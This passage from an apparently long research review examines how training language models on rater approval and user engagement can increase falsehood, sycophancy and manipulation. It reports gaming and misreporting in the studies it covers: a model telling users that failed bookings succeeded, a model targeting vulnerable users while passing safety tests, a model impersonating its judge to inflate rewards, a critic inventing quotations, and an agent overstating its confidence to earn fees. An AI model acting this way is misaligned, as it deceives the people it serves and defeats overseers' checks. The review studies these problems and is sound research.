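The results are fairly good evidence that the models hadn't lost knowledge, because the prompt contained the answer. They are weaker evidence that the models were indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense. A salesman who knows every product and says yes whenever a customer asks about a feature would score close to 1 on this index, because his claims don't vary with his beliefs. But he would be lying whenever he knew the feature was missing. The index therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the truth from one that states falsehoods only when the truth is unwelcome.

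The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. On 2,400 prompts for 100 kinds of assistant, the same training raised the frequency of each of four faults by about 8–10%: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. A language model labelled the responses, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

### Do raters reward confidence?

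In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) builds on Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth and argues that RLHF makes this indifference structural. For example, a chatbot with no access to delivery records may tell a customer that a parcel should arrive in three to five business days. In DeVilling's account, raters reward such fluent, polite answers and mark down "I don't know", which creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The word "liar" is a little misleading, because DeVilling explicitly does not attribute intentions to the model.

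DeVilling also argues that better calibration wouldn't be enough, because users need a model's wording to match its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, its users can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

This is a philosophical paper without experiments, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty ("I'm sure it's") and doubt ("I think it's") in public preference data. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, which shows a slight bias against doubt. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to prefer a plain statement to either.

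A reward model trained on such data showed a much stronger pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. A model can therefore sound certain just by omitting hedges. The models in that work date from 2023, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested still scored a wrong answer significantly higher without a hedge than with one.

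DeVilling is probably right that RLHF discourages doubt, but truth can still affect the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthful replies when other features were equal, and that most corrections that included an explanation were preferred to replies that agreed with a misconception. The harm from a bias against hedging also depends on what the model knows. Removing "I think" does no harm when the model knows the answer, but it turns an honest guess about a stranger's birthday into a hallucination.

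### When approval made models more truthful

The best-known early use of RLHF in a language model seems to have reduced false statements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the reply should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

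These figures compare GPT-3 with a model that had learned from the example answers as well as the rankings, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Still, they show that a company can train a model on human approval and end up with fewer falsehoods. The summarising result is also what one would expect if the raters' access to the facts matters most. Someone who has the document can notice an invented detail. (InstructGPT also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so its training evidently didn't eliminate hedging.)

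Most of the experiments that found harm used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their evaluators were often unusual. Wen and colleagues gave their human evaluators a few minutes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may judge by superficial features, but this is also a reason to expect similar errors in commercial rating. Liang and colleagues used a simulated customer for training, which could exaggerate the effect, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as evaluators favoured vague and sycophantic replies more than people did.

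Developers increasingly use automated evaluators in place of human raters, so the evaluators are a concern in themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with an AI judge that either emphasised or played down each one. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to playing them down. The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values to produce it.

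### Letting evaluators see the outcome

If the problem is that evaluators approve of answers they can't check, giving them more information should help. The simulated customer in the shop judged the assistant on how good the purchase looked at the time. In *RLHS*, the earlier paper that introduced the shop, Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on judgments the customer made after learning whether the purchase had the required feature. A language model simulated this outcome.

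They then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Utility in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

| | Judged before the outcome | Judged after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
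| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Real people therefore rated the misleading assistant as highly as the honest one until they found out what they had bought. On average, the misleading assistant's customers would have done better to buy nothing. This partly answers the objection about simulated evaluators, because an assistant trained to please simulated customers also misled human ones.

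The benefit of training on delayed judgments extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a benchmark of several hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 44% accuracy, the assistant trained on immediate judgments 43%, and the one trained on delayed judgments 50%. But the method needs a simulation that accurately shows how things turn out.

### Training with a critic

Another option is to have a second model look for mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with a considerably stronger model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stood in for a person overseeing an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems, so they could measure accuracy, but they kept the correct answers out of the training.

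In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it into solutions. By 60% of the way through training, the model did this almost every time. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern in a much less capable model, with people as evaluators instead of an AI.

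In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short case against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial reliability for much longer than without debate, and accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers.

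Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also found that the model exploited the judge even sooner when the judge was shown two solutions side by side, which is how most RLHF data is collected, than when the judge was shown one.

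Debate has its own incentive problem, because the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not the solution is wrong. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a chance to respond restored most of the lost accuracy, but the critic had still learned to make false accusations, and it shared all its parameters with the solver.

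## What happened when models were trained on engagement signals?

Paid raters follow instructions, and developers can give them documents to check answers against. Developers get users' reactions for free, through thumbs-up ratings, votes, purchases and return visits, but most people react to an answer without checking it. Users also write the prompts, which contain clues about what they would like to hear, while a model usually has no such clues about a paid rater.

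### Simulated users who reward bad news badly

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round the model held thousands of conversations, a second language model played the users and rated the replies, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. There were four kinds of conversation:

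- **Therapy:** the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gives a good rating to encouragement.
- **Booking:** the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tend to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions the error.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.
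- **Politics:** the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

The model began giving harmful replies within a few rounds, even though it had already had safety training. In the booking conversations, it began telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book.

Falsely reporting a booking is closer to lying than guessing a birthday, because the model's input includes the error message. It is harder to establish whether the model intends to mislead. When the researchers had a model from the therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

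Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't surprising that training produced it. They got a more interesting result when they made most of the users sensible.

### Targeting 2% of users

In this version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by using background information in the prompt, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the prompts did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

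An example with invented numbers shows how thumbs-up ratings can reward a model for treating even a small minority of users differently. Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of cautious ones, while everyone else gives a thumbs-up to 10% of encouraging replies and 70% of cautious ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that is cautious with everyone gets a thumbs-up 69.2% of the time, and a model that encourages everyone gets one 11.6% of the time. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users does best, at 70.4%.

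The formula for RLHF's best compromise implies the same thing. The new probability of a reply depends on the rewards for replies to that prompt, so the rarity of such prompts makes no difference at the optimum. Rarity could still slow learning, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading when they made the vulnerable group even smaller.

Standard tests did not detect most of this harmful behavior. Even when every user rewarded harmful replies, training often left the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

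The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the test scores, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is still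 manipulative but needn't involve a false statement, so the filter did work against falsehood in the narrow sense.

Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. None of the experiments involved real users. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less if a small minority of users is enough to produce the behaviour, since some real people plausibly rate chatbots in this way.

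### Competing for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted them to be persuasive while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article.

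For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments on both messages. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 new items of each kind.

They summarise the results in three pairs of figures:

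- a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation
- 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The first figure in each pair is the trained model's share of the audience's choices when it competed against the original model, minus 50%. So "6.3%" means it won 56.3% of the sales. The second figure is the relative increase in a rate that was usually low initially. Two of the pairs combine results from different training runs, as the table shows.

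| Task, model and training | Share won against the original model | Messages flagged as false or deceptive | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Election, Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Election, Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
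| Social media, Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The two sales figures come from different training methods. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. Only the two social media figures come from the same trained model.

Deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,000 to 26 in 1,000 after training. This small increase is doubtful because it comes entirely from one of the three detector runs that El and Zou averaged. In the other two runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

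The increase in the share of Qwen's social media posts flagged as false, from about 17 in 1,000 to 48, is much more reliable, because all three runs agree closely. But the same training made Llama's posts more popular and less often false. Llama started with a much higher rate, and after training its posts were still flagged more often than Qwen's.

### How El and Zou detected falsehood

To detect disinformation, GPT-4o looked for any number or quantitative claim missing from the source text. It could therefore catch a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the article reported at least 78. But this check would miss an invented quotation and would count a correct figure from another source as disinformation. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch amounted to an unfair or deceptive practice, a standard from US consumer law. One trained model, for example,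 advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The researchers checked 20 of the detector's verdicts in each category by hand. For sales deception and both kinds of disinformation, they agreed with 18 of the 20 in each. This is reassuring about clear cases, but half of each sample were flagged messages, while only about 2% of all messages are flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest message in 100, those errors would make up a large part of all flagged messages, and a sample of 20 is too small to reveal an error rate that low.

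The audience was also rather odd, with members drawn from a collection of character biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as often as before, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% in one of the four training runs and fell in the other three. Deceptive marketing still increased, by 18% on average.

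A small test with real people supports the simulated gains in sales. Participants saw pairs of pitches for 49 products and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. The test didn't measure whether false claims helped the pitches win. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge, whereas the simulated audience judged only the messages it was shown.

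### Votes on Reddit

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used approval from real people, taken from old conversations. On the discussion site Reddit, readers vote comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. Scott and Roberts trained a reward model on about 360,000 comments to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. It was right 71% of the time. They then used it to train six models, once with prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once with prompts from Reddit.

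The table shows the models' scores on TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary prompts | Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
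| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With ordinary prompts, all six models became less factual. With Reddit prompts, three became less factual and the three Pythia models became more factual, so the abstract's claim that factuality fell "across all conditions" is wrong. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only slightly. Scott and Roberts infer that the models retained their knowledge and that the karma signal itself favours popular misconceptions over accuracy.

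That is possible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. They are not percentages of true answers. They look like log-probabilities of fixed answers, and if they are, training could lower them just by changing how a model phrases things. Two Pythia models, one about 14 times the size of the other, also ended up with almost identical scores, which is suspicious. Training the same models with an unrelated reward would show how much of the change comes from karma and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

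Training on karma didn't consistently make the models more sycophantic either. Both Falcon models became less sycophantic with either set of prompts, while Llama became more so. One possible reason is that most people who vote on a Reddit comment are bystanders, who have less to gain from flattery than the person the comment addresses.

### Hearts in a commercial chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested an engagement signal on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later.

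The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and compared them on at least a million prompts each. Compared with the version with zero weight, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Only about one reply in 1,000 had received a heart before, so the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at a weight of 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3.

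The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had earned twice as many hearts as average. Training with the high weight on hearts raised the share of these replies from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. The researchers had chosen hearts because they were linked to continued use, but saying goodbye does little to keep people talking.

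None of the three reward models measures factual accuracy, so the fall in helpfulness doesn't show that false statements increased. Han and colleagues also warn that a reward model for heart reactions mainly measures positive tone. They recommend using it to approve new model versions only alongside other checks, including one for factuality.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of an engagement signal going wrong in a product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which was released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and later withdrawn. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

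A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than an endorsement of a user's false belief, while users' ratings score the endorsement 1 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores 0.2 higher overall. If they make up 50%, the endorsement scores 0.25 higher. With β = 2 and a model that initially endorses the belief 30% of the time, training would lower that rate to 22% at the 20% weighting and raise it to 41% at the 50% weighting. Training increases endorsement whenever the ratings make up more than a third of the total, even if both signals stay the same.

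Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. Measuring users' approval is a poor way to check a model trained to win approval, because sycophancy raises the score.

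By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that hallucination, deception and personality problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

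The incident shows that a large developer can accidentally make a popular model noticeably more sycophantic and miss it before release. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once. The problem also began before the update. OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

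Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of factual errors before and after the update, and sycophancy doesn't always cause such errors. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not reduce them, depending on how a company measures satisfaction. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success, but a user may return the next day without having learned whether the previous day's answers were true.

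### When persuasion needs more facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with models set up to persuade them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so the cause could be training on user ratings or something else.

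The researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies from two Llama models at each turn. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. (Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations had the opposite pattern. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed.)

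The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation did predict persuasion, and the models and prompts that produced the most claims also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

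This suggests that engagement signals can increase falsehood even if people don't prefer false replies. If people respond well to replies full of factual claims and can't check them, training favours more claims, and a model without enough true ones will add false ones. This would also explain why the results vary so much, since a signal that mostly rewards a cheerful tone, as hearts do, does less to encourage extra claims.

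The effect may be weaker in commercial models than the experiments with small ones suggest. Using the reward model to choose replies made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive on average, perhaps because their replies vary less. With simulated audiences, whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the model and the audience. The evidence therefore supports the claim that engagement signals can make false statements more common, but not that they generally do. Giving Meta's three chatbots, which differ only in the weight on hearts, the same test of factual accuracy could show whether the effect occurs in a real product.

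## Does a chatbot that needs its users gain by misleading them?

In most experiments on engagement signals, users reacted in a fixed way while the model changed to suit them. Real users can adapt too. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters everyone may discount its praise, and someone who catches it inventing facts may stop using it. Game theory studies situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Its central concept is an equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

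### Persuading a user who knows the odds

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a prosecutor can make a rational judge convict more often by choosing which evidence to gather, even if the judge knows how the prosecutor chooses. Evidence can't change how strongly the judge believes defendants are guilty on average across all cases, but the prosecutor can influence how often the judge's belief in a particular case is just strong enough to convict.

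Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, apply this idea to chatbots that offer emotional support. In their model, the chatbot knows whether a user needs support, but the user doesn't. A share *p* of users need it, and a user keeps chatting only if the probability of needing support is at least *x*. The chatbot gains whenever a user keeps chatting. Its developer decides in advance how often it will send each message, and users know this policy. If *p* is below *x*, the chatbot's best policy is to tell everyone who needs support that they do, and to tell the same thing to a share of the others:

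**share of the others misled = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x***

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.5. The formula gives 0.43, so among 100 users the chatbot correctly tells 30 that they need support and falsely tells 30 of the other 70 the same thing. Anyone who gets this message has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to make them stay. Engagement is therefore 60%, whereas nobody would have stayed without a message. If the chatbot misled one more user, each recipient's chance of needing support would fall below 50% and everyone would leave.

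In this example, a user gets 0.5 for staying when they need support or leaving when they don't, and nothing otherwise. The table compares the chatbot's best policy with some alternatives.

| What the chatbot does | Users who stay | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no message | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always tells the truth | 30% | 0.50 |
| Misleads 43% of those who don't need support | 60% | 0.35 |
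| Tells everyone they need support, and users know this | 0% | 0.35 |
| Tells everyone they need support, and users believe it | 100% | 0.15 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gains by misleading people without making them worse off in expectation. Their conclusion holds compared with a chatbot that sends no message, since the average payoff is 0.35 either way. But they mistakenly treat a truthful chatbot as if it also had no engagement. The 30 users who need support would believe a truthful message and stay, raising the average payoff to 0.50. The misleading policy therefore leaves users an average of 0.15 worse off than honesty would, which is everything they could have gained from the chatbot's information.

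The claim also depends on users knowing how often the chatbot misleads them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a developer commits to a policy by fixing a model's parameters and releasing it. This stops the developer from changing the policy mid-conversation, but it doesn't tell users what the policy is. As the last row shows, users who wrongly believe the chatbot is honest can do worse than if it had said nothing.

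Sceptical users are harder to mislead. If people stay only when they believe there is at least a 75% chance they need support, the chatbot can mislead only 14% of those who don't need it, and engagement falls to 40%. Users are also harder to mislead if they have some idea of how they are feeling. If their own impression is right 80% of the time, a chatbot that wants to persuade even those who feel fine can mislead only 11% of those who don't need support, instead of 43%.

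### Misleading people with true statements

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which a perfectly rational user tries to work out whether a claim is true. In each round, the user expresses an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot reports whichever piece best supports the user's opinion. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

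When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, this happened in half the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made it less common, but still more common than with an impartial chatbot, because the chatbot could choose which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but didn't solve the problem. Warned users noticed the sycophancy when the chatbot could invent evidence and nearly every reply was sycophantic, but it was harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts. So even if training eliminated hallucinations, a sycophantic chatbot could still leave some people with false beliefs.

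This chatbot has no plan to convince anyone of anything. It supports whatever the user says, and the false certainty is a side effect.

### Exaggerating confidence to get work

In Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti's *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. In their experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. A user who does the task personally always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50, for a net gain of 0.50. Delegating costs 0.10, and the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. The user gains 0.75 on average by delegating an easy task and 0.05 by delegating a hard one. The task's difficulty is revealed only to the agent, which reports either high or low confidence.

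The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, meaning how often it finds tasks easy. A single report can make the user think the agent is more honest but less able. Suppose every dishonest agent always reports high confidence. A report of low confidence then proves that the agent is honest, but it also suggests that the agent is less able, because it found the task hard. If able agents find 20% of tasks hard and less able ones 80%, a user who initially thought the agent 50% likely to be able would now think it only 20% likely.

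Arghal and colleagues prove that, in their two-round game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium for an agent that maximises its fees. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck for any failure after a high-confidence report, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent could then report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

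How much the agent should exaggerate depends on its reputation and its patience. Suppose a failure would cost it the next fee, and let *w* be the weight it puts on the current round. Claiming high confidence on a hard task earns the fee now, worth *w*, but carries an 85% chance of losing the next one, worth 1 − *w*. Exaggerating every time is profitable if *w* is greater than 0.85 × (1 − *w*), which is true when *w* is above about 0.46. A more patient agent exaggerates on only some hard tasks. An agent whose reputation is good enough to keep the next fee after a failure should exaggerate every time, however patient it is.

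The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told the model its exact chance of success, described it as "strategic" and asked it to maximise its payoff. They tested 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first round. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks, and on at least half of them in 75 of the 100 combinations. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks.

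But the model didn't follow the predicted equilibrium closely:

- Where it should have exaggerated on every hard task, it did so 72% of the time. It put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68% on average, though the user was certain to do so.
- Where its reputation could survive a failure, it still exaggerated less when the second round mattered more. It expected less than half of the next fee, when in fact it was guaranteed the whole fee.
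- In 36 of the 100 combinations, the user trusted the agent too little for any report to affect its pay. At least 11 of the 75 combinations with frequent exaggeration must be among these, so the model was sometimes exaggerating for no gain.

In 95% of cases where the model's estimated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate. Its main mistake was about how the user would behave.

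The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence was 9.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy outside the game and 19.2 points higher inside it. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The researchers calculate that, in the original version of the game, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerates would recover less than a third of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information.

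All this comes from one model that had been told to be strategic. It is good evidence that a model can exaggerate its confidence for gain under such a prompt, but weak evidence that an ordinary chatbot does so.

### When users leave

The threat of losing customers can make it worthwhile to avoid false answers. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from a language model, decide how carefully to check them and resell them. A user who receives a hallucination notices it and leaves for good. Checking is worthwhile for the firm if

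**cost of checking ≤ discount factor × reduction in the risk of a hallucination × future profit from the user**

The discount factor is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. Suppose it is 0.95, and checking lowers the risk from 20% to 5%. The right-hand side is then 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%, of the future profit from the user, so a check that costs 1 cent is worthwhile if that profit is at least about 7 cents. If the firm doesn't value the future at all, it never checks.

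The model also predicts more checking and higher prices in markets where more users would suffer badly from a false answer, such as law and medicine. In the paper's numerical example, firms switch to a more expensive and more reliable language model once these users make up about 26% of the market.

This incentive to check answers depends on users noticing errors. If they notice only one hallucination in ten, the benefit of checking falls to about a tenth, and the same 1-cent check is worth its cost only if the future profit at stake is at least about 70 cents. A user who asks for a stranger's birthday may never find out that the answer was wrong. Even a firm that checks has a reason to concentrate on errors that users are likely to catch, such as a broken link.

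Users also have to leave because an answer is false, not because it is unwelcome. The evidence about this is mixed:

- In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions if it had been sycophantic.
- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found almost the opposite when they made an already sycophantic chatbot more so. People found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant.
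- *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped having conversations with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks.

These findings are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. None of them shows that users punish false statements they haven't noticed.

Competition can help even when every provider is biased, as long as the biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical chatbots, each of which favours the drugs of the company that provides it. If all the relevant companies take part, a weighted average of the chatbots' goals matches the doctor's goal of choosing the best treatment. They prove that if the goals match in this way, and a perfectly aligned chatbot could have led the doctor to the best decision, then in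 equilibrium the doctor does as well with the biased chatbots as with the aligned one.

But if every provider benefits when users believe they need more support, averaging their goals doesn't remove the shared bias. Competition might still help if people could compare the chatbots' accuracy, but to do that they would again have to find out which answers were false.

### Paying someone to check

If users can't see errors, a provider could use an auditor. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a model that answers questions (the solver) and a second model that decides which answers to check. They assume that the solver gets some benefit from giving a persuasive wrong answer, as it might after RLHF. The auditor earns a reward for catching such an answer but pays a cost for each check and a penalty for each false alarm. In equilibrium,

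**share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)**

**share of answers checked = solver's benefit from a bad answer / (reward for a good answer − reward when caught)**

Suppose the auditor earns 5 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each check and loses nothing extra for a false alarm. Then 80% of answers are good. If the solver gets 1 point for a good answer, gains 1 from a bad one and loses 3 when caught, the auditor checks 25% of answers.

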